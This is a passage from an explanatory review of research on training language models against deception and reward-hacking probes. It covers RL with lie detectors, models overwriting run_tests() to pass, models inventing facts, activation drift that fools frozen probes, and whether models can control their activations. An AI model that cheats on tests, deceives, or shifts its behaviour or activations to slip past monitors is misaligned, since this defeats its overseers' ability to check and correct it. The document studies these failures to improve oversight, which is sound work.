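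A fixed KL coefficient lets models of different sizes move different distances from their starting points. The researchers therefore used a controller to hold the KL divergence near 0.15, raising the penalty when the divergence was higher and lowering it when it was lower. They used a LoRA rank of 256 at every size, which is an eighth of the full rank of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix but only a sixty-fourth for a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix. They don't expect this to matter, because earlier work found that the benefits of a higher rank level off well below 256.

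The main measure is undetected deception, the share of all answers that are lies and score below 0.999 on the detector. When the detector used for labelling caught 99% of lies (a true positive rate, or TPR, of 99%), undetected deception fell from 34% for the 1B Llama to 14% for the 405B one. The decline was statistically robust at TPRs of 80% and above, even without the 405B model, which the researchers trained only once at each setting. At lower TPRs, the decline was barely significant and depended on including the 405B model. In the Qwen family, undetected deception fell clearly with size at TPRs of 90% and 99%, but showed no significant trend at 70% or below.

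In 2025, Cundy and Gleave's results varied too much to show a clear trend across Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. At true positive rates above 90%, all three sizes rarely lied. The two findings are compatible because the earlier comparison covered an eightfold range of sizes and the later one a 405-fold range. The detector already worked better on larger models in 2025, scoring 0.981 on the 1B model and 0.995 on the 70B model, where 1 would be perfect.

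The drop from 34% to 14% understates the benefit of a better detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared models at the same true positive rate, so a more accurate probe produced fewer false alarms rather than catching more lies. A developer who fixed the false alarm rate instead would catch a larger share of lies with a larger model.

### Why did the larger models lie less?

Much of the trend existed before any training against the detector. Without this training, the smallest models lied in about 80% of their answers and the largest in under 20%. A final rate of 14% is therefore a large improvement for the smallest models but not far below where the largest started. Some of the small models' "lies" were probably mistakes, because the judge counted claims that the prompt didn't support, and small models often made things up.

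Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to separate the influences statistically. They measured how reliably each reward model scored undetected lies above honest answers, and how often each model told undetected lies after ordinary fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning. Both measures helped predict the final rate of undetected deception, about equally in most conditions. The researchers note that this is a correlation, and that some unmeasured effect of model size could influence both measures and the final rate.

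At TPRs of 80% and below, larger reward models were better at ranking undetected lies above the truth. At higher TPRs, size made no clear difference, perhaps because the detector missed too few lies for the reward models to learn from. So with a mediocre detector, the larger models were pushed harder towards lies that the detector misses, but they also started out more honest, which compensated for the push. A developer who started with a large model that already lied often would not have that protection.

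The researchers take the results as evidence that oversight through probes can keep pace with more capable models. That is reasonable for the procedure they tested, but the detector only labelled existing answers, so the models had no incentive to hide anything in their activations. The lies also contradicted facts in the prompt, so another language model could have found them by reading the text. None of the models reasoned in writing before answering, about the detector or anything else.

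### Without trusted raters, or with the wrong data

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the cheaper variant at scale, in which nobody checks flagged answers and each gets a reward of −1. At TPRs of 90% and above, it led to roughly 10 to 20% undetected deception, about the same as the full procedure. At lower TPRs the results were noisy. The two procedures differ only in how they treat honest answers that are wrongly flagged, and there were few of those. Even with a threshold low enough to catch every lie, the detector for the 8B Llama flagged only 10.3% of honest answers.

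False alarms rose sharply when the detector's training data came from datasets other than DolusChat. The researchers fitted detectors on MASK, a set of 1,000 examples in which the prompt pressures the model to lie, and on TrueFalseFacts, a set of 612 simple true or false statements. They then used these detectors to label DolusChat. Hollinsworth and colleagues report the following shares of honest answers wrongly flagged at a true positive rate of 90%.

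| Data used to fit the detector | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43 to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

The trained models told about as many undetected lies as before, but checking their answers cost more. If a detector flags two thirds of honest answers, the expensive raters have to check most of the dataset, so the detector saves very little money.

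The cheaper variant matched the full procedure even with a MASK detector that flagged about half of the 8B Llama's honest answers. A rough calculation suggests why. The truthful answer wins 88% of comparisons when the detector flags only the lie, and 50% when it flags both answers. If the two kinds of pairs are equally common, the truthful answer still wins about 69% of the time. But for the largest Qwen model, the false alarm rate came close to 100% at the highest TPRs. Nearly every label would then be random, and the reward model would learn almost nothing about honesty.

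A detector can also work poorly when the answers it was fitted on and the answers it is used on cover the same topic but come from different writers. When the researchers fitted the detector on answers from commercial models and then trained on the 8B Llama's own answers, it flagged more than half of the honest answers at high TPRs. Fitting it on the Llama's own answers mostly fixed this. Using a larger model did not by itself prevent the problem. When the detector was instead fitted on the model's own answers and used on the commercial models' answers, false alarms increased much more for the 70B model than for the 8B one.

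### Lies that nobody asked for

To collect deceptive answers, Hollinsworth and colleagues usually told the models to deceive. Some lies came without that instruction: 271 of 2,979 in the 8B model's test data and 122 of 2,928 in the 70B model's. The detector caught nearly all of the instructed lies but only 9% of the uninstructed ones for the 8B model and 2% for the 70B model.

The uninstructed lies were subtle, and some might not be lies at all. In one case, the "deceptive" answer disclosed a security failure in almost the same words as the truthful answer. The low figures may therefore be partly due to wrong labels, but they are no evidence that a larger model's spontaneous lies are easier to read.

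*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a newer study from the UK AI Security Institute, found a similar gap. The researchers tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The researchers also trained 13 reasoning models to lie and used the models' written reasoning to verify that they believed the opposite of what they said. The probes did much worse on these models than on prompted lies from the same models before the training.

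Kumar's results suggest one reason. The Gemma models were told to lie, but 29 to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct. The probes scored these as high as real lies, so they may have been detecting the instruction rather than the lie. More capable models follow instructions better, which could make prompted lying look easier to detect even if unprompted lying is no easier to detect.

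Kumar's probes did worst on the largest model when the models were asked to answer in eight styles, such as pirate talk or sarcasm, but the choice of layer seems to explain most of the drop. The mean AUROC was 0.65 at 1B, 0.76 at 4B, 0.61 at 12B and 0.49 at 27B. Kumar attributes the drop to narrow training data, since probes also trained on four of the styles scored 0.98 on the other four at both 4B and 27B. But in the second experiment, the 27B probe read layer 34 instead of layer 27 and averaged 0.92 over the eight styles, even without any styled training data. Neither experiment supports the idea that a larger model inherently hides deception better.

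### Models that reason about their detector

The selection argument assumes that cheats get past the probe by accident, which would no longer be true if the model were trying to evade the probe.

Suppose half of a model's programs cheat, and a probe catches 99.9% of cheats and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest programs. The probe misses one cheat for every 999 honest programs it leaves unflagged. If the model deliberately gets one cheat in a hundred past the probe, there is one missed cheat for every 91 unflagged honest programs. If it succeeds half the time, there is one for every two. In that last case, with the rewards used earlier, missed cheats would become as common as unflagged honest programs about ten times sooner than if the probe missed cheats only by accident.

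Supporters of training on probes reply that this kind of deliberate evasion is very hard. They compare it to a person trying to defeat a lie detector that was built from a scan of their brain and is right 99.9% of the time, even about lies they hardly notice themselves. They say it isn't obvious how the person would do this, and they think it would be considerably harder than scheming within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token.

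The analogy is a good reason not to assume that any clever model can defeat any probe. But the detector in it has an accuracy that current probes reach only on familiar kinds of lies. The analogy also leaves out training. Over thousands of attempts, a person rewarded each time the detector failed to go off could drift into habits of thought that don't trigger it, without understanding how it works. Critics of the analogy make this point, and training that rewards the cheats a detector misses works the same way.

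*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, 2025) tested whether models can control their own activations. It showed models sentences with labels computed from those activations and found that the models could learn to produce activations matching a requested label, though only for a limited set of directions. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) objects that an outside observer could work out what the labels meant from the text alone, so a model could succeed without access to its own internal states.

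In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) asked models to raise or lower a score computed from their activations and showed them the result after every turn. When the models could choose their own sentences, the best one moved its score by 24 points on a 100-point scale. But its sentences also moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so it was probably learning which sentences score well rather than controlling its activations.

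With the sentence fixed, so that only the internal processing could change, seven of ten models showed no control over the score. In the other three, the gap between trying to raise the score and trying to lower it was at most 1.8 points. None of the eight models tested against probes for deception and five other concepts managed to lower the scores on average, and reasoning in writing first didn't help. By comparison, the scores drifted by tens of points during a conversation, whatever the model was trying to do.

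These results support the reply for current models of moderate size, which can't yet hide a given sentence from a probe just by trying. They are less reassuring when a model can choose its sentences, because then it doesn't need to control its activations. But the easy gains came when the scores were arbitrary and the model could write about any subject. A model writing a program that cheats has less freedom, because the program still has to cheat.

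The tests also gave the models at most 30 turns and never changed their weights. In earlier work cited by Baldelli and colleagues, however, fine-tuning taught a model to evade monitors it had not seen. All ten models had between 9 and 32 billion parameters. The three with some control were among the larger ones, at 27 to 31 billion, but Qwen3-32B showed none, while the newer Qwen3.5-27B showed the most. Size alone therefore doesn't explain which models have the ability, and a developer would have to test each new model for it.

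## When the detector falls silent, how can one tell what changed?

Training against a frozen probe can change both the programs a model writes and the activations it computes for a given program. A developer who compares only the scores before and after training can't tell which change lowered the score.

Changing one thing at a time separates them. Let s(M, T) be the average score that the frozen probe gives to texts T when model M reads them. Let M₀ be the model before training and T₀ the texts it writes, and let M₁ and T₁ be the model and its texts after training. The fall in the score is then

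s(M₀, T₀) − s(M₁, T₁) = [s(M₀, T₀) − s(M₀, T₁)] + [s(M₀, T₁) − s(M₁, T₁)].

Only a change in the text can contribute to the left-hand bracket, because the original model reads both sets of texts, while the right-hand bracket isolates the change in activations by having both models read the same texts. Suppose the average score falls from 0.80 to 0.25, and is 0.55 when the original model reads the new programs. The change in text then accounts for 0.25 of the fall, and the change in activations for the other 0.30.

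In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) use this comparison on a model they trained against a probe. They call the part due to activations "representation drift" and subtract in the opposite order, so the drift in this example would be −0.30.

The split doesn't show whether the change is good or bad. The new text may be honest work or a better-worded cheat. The new activations may hide the cheat, or the model may no longer represent the cheat as deceptive. Telling these possibilities apart takes further tests.

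### What each test can establish

To find out whether a model still cheats, a developer needs a measure of behaviour that was not used in training, such as tests the model cannot see or alter. The measure should also cover the quality of the work. In 12 of their 670 training runs, Wong and colleagues' model largely gave up on the task. This happened in 40% of runs when the penalty was heavy and proportional to the probe's score. Asked to count certain integers up to n, one such model wrote a program that returned n, and the probe scored it 0.03. A developer who measured only cheating would have counted this as a success.

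A narrow definition of cheating causes a different problem. Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to remove every program that met their definition from training, but the model still learned to cheat in four of ten runs. The labels covered only programs that overwrote the tests and failed the real ones. Training still included failed attempts at cheating and programs that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, so the model's tendency to cheat kept growing.

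The developer can have the original and trained models read the same stored set of cheating programs, then score both models' activations with the old probe. Because the text is identical, a lower score from the trained model means that it represents the text differently. But ordinary training also changes activations, so the result means little without a control model trained on the same task but not against the probe.

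A held-out probe is one that the developer fits to the original model and keeps out of training. If the probe used in training fails but the held-out ones still work, the change is probably specific to that probe's direction. If they all fail, either the change is broad or the probes share a weakness. Wong and colleagues found a shared weakness among language models that judge the text of an answer. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%.

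A retrained probe shows whether the information is still linearly readable in the trained model, but not whether the model uses it. A low AUROC could mean that the information is gone, that it is now encoded nonlinearly, or that the new probe had too few training examples. A model that has almost stopped cheating produces few cheating programs to train the probe on, so the developer may have to get them from another source.

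To test whether the model still represents cheating as deceptive, the developer can retrain the probe on other kinds of lies, rather than on cheating and honest programs, and then apply it to cheating programs.

Only causal intervention shows what the model uses. A developer who suspects a pure readout shift can add back the vector that training seems to have subtracted. If the old probe then flags the cheats again and the model cheats just as often, that is good evidence that the shift affected only the readout. If the rate of cheating changes, and a random vector of the same length doesn't change it, the direction matters to the behaviour.

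Together, the tests suggest these interpretations, provided the old probe flagged the fixed transcripts when the original model read them. If it didn't, its failure to flag them after training would not be evidence of a change.

| Does the model still cheat? | Old probe on fixed cheating transcripts | New deception probe, fitted to other lies, on the same transcripts | Most likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
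| No | Flags them | Flags them | The model has stopped cheating, and the old probe still works |
| No | Misses them | Flags them | The model has stopped cheating, but its activations have shifted too |
| Yes | Flags them | Flags them | The wording has shifted |
| Yes | Misses them | Flags them | The activations have shifted |
| Yes | Misses them | Misses them, though it detects other lies | The model represents cheating as acceptable |
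| Yes or no | Misses them | Misses them, and can't detect other lies either | Deception has become unreadable to linear probes |

Real results will rarely be this clean, because training can change the wording and the activations in the same run.

### When the concept stays readable

A retrained probe may still detect deception even if the model is no longer deceptive underneath. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, describe a case where behaviour changed but the concept stayed readable. They did not train the models, but told them not to mention something, for example asking Llama-3.1-8B to describe an arctic environment without mentioning a white bear.

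The instruction worked. When told to include one of the 17 tested concepts, the model used one of the concept's names in 48% of its answers. It did so in 10% of answers when given no instruction about the concept, and never when told to avoid it.

Linear probes could still detect the forbidden concepts, with a mean AUROC of 0.86 on last-token activations and 0.92 on activations averaged over all tokens. Their scores were highest when the model had to include the concept, lower when it had to avoid it, and much lower when the prompt didn't bring it up. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B showed the same order when the prompt described the forbidden concept without naming it.

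This is partly unsurprising, because an instruction not to mention a white bear contains the words "white bear", and an average over all tokens includes them. A description such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" avoids the name but still refers to the animal. So the probes may partly be detecting the instruction.

The forbidden concepts did affect the answers slightly, making them closer in meaning to the concept than answers to prompts that never raised it (by 0.012 on a similarity measure). Models that had to avoid mentioning self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning instead.

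Ramnauth and Scassellati point out that their evidence is correlational. The model may need to represent the concept to avoid it, or the representation may just accompany the avoidance. Either way, a model that has learned not to cheat could still represent cheating clearly. The Llama model that answered a question about bombs with a recipe for a "bomb dish" may be an example, since a new probe still reacted to the word. A high AUROC from a retrained probe therefore means that an auditor can still use a probe on the model, but it isn't evidence that the bad behaviour has survived.

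### A toxicity experiment with three kinds of probe

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested the training probes, held-out probes and retrained probes on the same models, and measured behaviour separately. They had a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training respond to toxic comments from an online collection, and a text classifier judged whether each response was toxic. Each probe was linear, read layer 20 and was trained on 500 responses.

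In one experiment, Wehner and Fritz used the probe only to select training data. The original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. For each comment, the response with the lowest probe score became the preferred answer and the one with the highest score became the rejected answer. They then trained the model with DPO on 70% of these pairs. For comparison, they repeated the procedure using the text classifier to select the pairs.

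In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the toxic comments themselves, which normally makes it more toxic, and added a frozen probe's score to the loss.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC of training probes | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chooses pairs | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses pairs | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
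| DPO, ten probes choose pairs | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| The same, with a penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| The same, with a penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22 to 23% of responses were toxic. DPO with one probe cut this to 14%, and the training probe still had an AUROC of 0.977. If the model had learned to write toxic responses that this probe misses, the probe's AUROC should have dropped. So the model's behaviour seems to have really changed, and the probe can still read its representation of toxicity.

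Surprisingly, probes did worst on the model trained with the text classifier, even though that training never used a probe. A retrained probe reached only 0.770 on that model, compared with 0.926 on the model trained with one probe. A developer who saw a fall to 0.770 after training against a probe would probably suspect evasion, but evasion can't explain the result here.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with a probe preserves the representation because the model has to tell preferred from rejected responses by the feature that the probe reads. This may be right, but a model trained with the text classifier also has to tell toxic from harmless responses, so it is unclear why it would lose the feature. Alternatively, the classifier, which also supplies the test labels, may have removed the responses it rated most clearly toxic. The remaining toxic responses would then be borderline by its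 standard, and harder for any probe to separate from harmless ones.

The penalty in the loss changed behaviour much less, reducing toxic responses only from 38% to 35%. The training probe's AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.942, but a retrained probe reached 0.973, so the information was still there, along a slightly different direction. Wehner and Fritz describe this as partial evasion. They think the AUROC fell so little because training lowered the scores of toxic and harmless text together, mostly preserving their order, much like the uniform shift along −w.

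They also tried penalty weights from 1 to 1,000 with ten probes. The best way to combine the probes was to rotate through them one at a time, which gave between 32% and 37% toxic responses across this range. If the penalty mainly acted on behaviour, a thousandfold increase should have had a clearer effect.

Using ten probes did little to improve the model's behaviour. The probes were fairly different from each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between their weights, though random directions would be much closer to zero. With DPO, the ensemble raised the AUROC of held-out probes from 0.938 to 0.994 but didn't make the model less toxic. With the penalty in the loss, it brought no clear gain. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles are largely unnecessary if a developer can retrain a probe afterwards.

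These results come from one training run per setting on a model with 1 billion parameters, with toxicity measured on only 100 prompts. With so few prompts, a fall from 23% to 14% is about 1.7 standard errors, which is only suggestive. The difference between 35% and 38% is well within the noise. Fine-tuning without a penalty gave 38% in one part of the paper and 40% in another.

Toxicity is also visible in the text, so the experiment can't show how the method would work on deception. Wehner and Fritz say they can't tell whether the model has stopped reasoning in a toxic way or still does so while writing harmless responses. Their probes can still detect toxicity, but the white bear experiment suggests that this is compatible with both possibilities. They would need a causal intervention to tell which is true.

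### Models that overwrite their own tests

Cheating at programming is closer to what developers worry about. Wong, Engels and Nanda first described their experiment in the post *Steering RL Training* (December 2025). They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems. In each prompt, they told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solution. A loophole lets the model replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. The model gets 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles.

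Before training, the model tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of its answers. After training without any safeguard, it did so and failed the real tests in about 79% of answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem but also overwrote the tests.

The researchers then penalised programs that a linear probe flagged. In three runs, the cheating rate stayed at about zero, with at most three cheating programs in any run. The probe was only 80% accurate during training. For comparison, they simulated a 90%-accurate monitor by flipping a tenth of the true labels at random. With that monitor, the model learned to cheat in one run, which brought the average cheating rate to 15%.

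The probe may have worked better than the more accurate simulated monitor because the simulated monitor still left the model a reason to cheat. This is simpler than the possibility the researchers raised, that the probe was detecting some precursor of cheating. Each run produced about 51,200 programs, nearly all of them honest, so the probe's 80% accuracy means that it wrongly flagged about one honest program in five. That figure depends almost not at all on how many cheats the probe would catch. The simulated monitor missed 10% of cheats by design. A caught cheat earned a reward of 0.5, the same as an honest program that fails, and a missed one earned 3.5, so the average cheat earned 0.8. On a problem the model couldn't solve, cheating therefore still earned more on average than an honest attempt.

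The post did not determine how the probe had affected the model's activations. In runs where the model learned to cheat, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points during training, but there were too few such runs to say why.

### Less encouraging results with more runs

Two papers followed in 2026. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* adds a medical chat task in which the model earns part of the reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. It reports that the best interventions prevented a significant increase in cheating with little loss of performance, but that results varied a lot between runs.

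*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* uses ten runs per setting and trains for twice as long. Most runs learned to overwrite the tests despite a penalty from a probe, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the original.

The difference between the probes probably explains much of the contrast. The December probe was built from programs that exploited this loophole. The later one was built from examples of other kinds of deception, such as lies and deliberate underperformance, and it detected only 51% of test-overwriting programs before training began. The later probe provides a more realistic test, because a developer who already knew about the loophole could close it.

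Wong and colleagues measured how much changes in the text and changes in the activations each contributed to the fall in the score. In every run with this penalty, the text changed first, as the model learned to cheat in ways that the probe would have missed even on the original model's activations. The activations drifted only after cheating had become common, and by the end the average drift was −0.24.

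The drift was largest at layer 22, which the probe read. Probes fitted to the same data at other layers showed some drift at layer 18, none at layer 9, and a slight drift in the opposite direction at layers 27 and 35. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned to shift the particular activations that the penalty depended on.

That claim is striking because policy-gradient training has no term that directly rewards such a shift. Wong and colleagues say their result contradicts the earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues.

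They also trained with a probe fitted to test-overwriting programs from three earlier runs. When they repeated those three runs with the same random seeds, which mainly set the order of the problems, the model didn't cheat and there was no drift. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the drift averaged −0.32. The order of the problems seems unlikely to matter so much, and three repeated runs are a small sample. These runs also used an easier set of problems, and Wong and colleagues found that easier problems make cheating less common even without a monitor, so the probe may not be the only reason cheating was suppressed.

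One run shows why a developer should test the activations even when behaviour looks perfect. With a low threshold, the probe initially flagged about 60% of the model's programs, all honest. The model never learned to cheat, and by the end of training the probe flagged almost nothing. But when Wong and colleagues had the trained model read stored cheating programs, the probe caught only 48% of them, compared with 89% before training. If the model had started to cheat later, the probe would have missed about half of its cheating programs.

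Discarding flagged programs instead of penalising them removed the drift completely in the runs with probes, but some of those models still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed. The researchers recommend this method for probes, combined with a low threshold and easier problems.

On the medical task, the combination reduced the rate of agreeing with wrong diagnoses to that of a model trained without the loophole. The probe's threshold there was so low that it flagged 48% of acceptable answers in a test. On a third task, writing biographies, the model learned to invent facts, and the improved probe method reduced this by only 9 percentage points. That probe caught 68% of invented biographies in the test data but only about 30% of those that appeared in training.

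An earlier abstract for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, on the ICML conference website, says that the improved methods cut cheating on the medical and biography tasks from 70–100% to zero. The later version says only that some of the methods returned cheating to its level before training, and the biography result supports this weaker claim.

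### Does training change what the model counts as deceptive?

A researcher at FAR.AI who worked on the study by Taufeeque and colleagues offered a different explanation in a comment under the December post. On this account, reinforcement learning makes the model produce cheating programs and then makes those programs more likely, and in the process the model stops representing cheating as deceptive, so it isn't learning to fool the probe in particular.

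To test this, the researcher gave the models a quiz about whether it is deceptive to override an evaluation. A higher score means the model's answers treat overriding as less wrong. The researcher also had each model read a fixed set of cheating programs and measured how far the probe's score at layer 22 moved. In two further experiments, the researcher trained the original model on cheating programs by ordinary fine-tuning, with no reward and no probe.

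| Training | Change in the probe's score | Quiz answers that accept overriding the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning without a probe | −0.17 | 10 of 20 |
| Reinforcement learning with a probe penalty | −0.25 | 14 of 20 |
| Fine-tuning on cheats written by the models that evaded the probe | −0.27 | 12 of 20 |
| Fine-tuning on sneaky cheats that the original model wrote on request | −0.13 | 10 of 20 |

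The model trained without a probe is the control needed to test the claim of targeted evasion. About two thirds of the shift occurred in that model too, so the probe can't have caused most of it. Fine-tuning a model to imitate the cheats reproduced the whole shift, although nothing in that training depended on the model's activations at layer 22 or on the probe.

The probe may still have contributed indirectly, by influencing which cheats the model learned to write. The researcher compares two short programs chosen for illustration. A model trained without the probe wrote code that returned its input unchanged, and openly labeled it a placeholder in a comment. A model trained with the penalty wrote a fake test that printed plausible output. If the penalty selects for sneakier cheats, and learning to write them changes the model more, that could explain the larger shift. The wording would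 then change first and the activations would change as a result, which is the order Wong and colleagues observed.

The quiz is useful because a model that had only shifted its activations to avoid detection by the probe should answer questions about cheating as before. But 20 questions provide only a rough measure. If the answers are treated as independent, the rise from 6 to 10 is only about 1.3 standard errors, and the difference between 10 and 14 is no clearer. The rise from 6 to 14 is about 2.8 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance.

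The quiz answers are also only text from a model that has learned to produce cheats. Such a model might come to write more permissively about cheating and still represent the cheats as deceptive. A better test would be to fit a new deception probe to the trained model's activations on other lies, then apply it to the model's cheats. If that probe flagged the cheats, that would be evidence against the belief-change explanation.

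The evidence from different layers is mixed. Wong and colleagues read the concentration of drift at layer 22 as a sign of targeting. The FAR.AI researcher replies that the team chose layer 22 because deception was easiest to read there, so a real change in what the model counts as deceptive would also be most visible there. The researcher adds that activations at layer 27 also shifted a lot, and in much the same way in models that never had a monitor, which makes targeting less convincing. But if the model had simply stopped representing cheating as deceptive, one would expect probes at later layers to detect less deception too, and in Wong and colleagues' runs they detected slightly more. Moving the penalty to layer 18 would help to settle this, because if the largest drift moved with it, the penalty would have to be the cause.

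The run in which the model never cheated is the hardest to explain as a change in belief. That model had no cheating programs of its own to learn from, yet its activations drifted by about −0.2 and the probe lost nearly half of its ability to detect cheating. The runs on new seeds are hard to explain for a similar reason: the drift was even larger, although the probe suppressed cheating. A more natural explanation for these cases is that the penalty kept falling on honest programs and the reward reinforced any drift that happened to lower their probe scores.

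The runs that discarded flagged programs are harder to interpret. Some of those models learned to cheat without any drift, whereas the belief-change explanation predicts that learning from cheats should shift the activations. But Wong and colleagues measured drift on the models' own programs. The cheats that survived were those the probe already scored near zero, so their scores couldn't fall by much. Having these models read a fixed set of high-scoring cheats would show whether their activations had shifted.

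So both mechanisms may be at work, in proportions that depend on how often the model cheats during training and how often the probe penalises honest work. The FAR.AI researcher accepts that, whichever explanation is right, a developer has to check a monitor after training against it. But the remedies differ. If the activations have only shifted, refitting the deception probe should work. If learning from cheats has led the model to treat cheating as acceptable, the developer needs to keep cheats out of its training.
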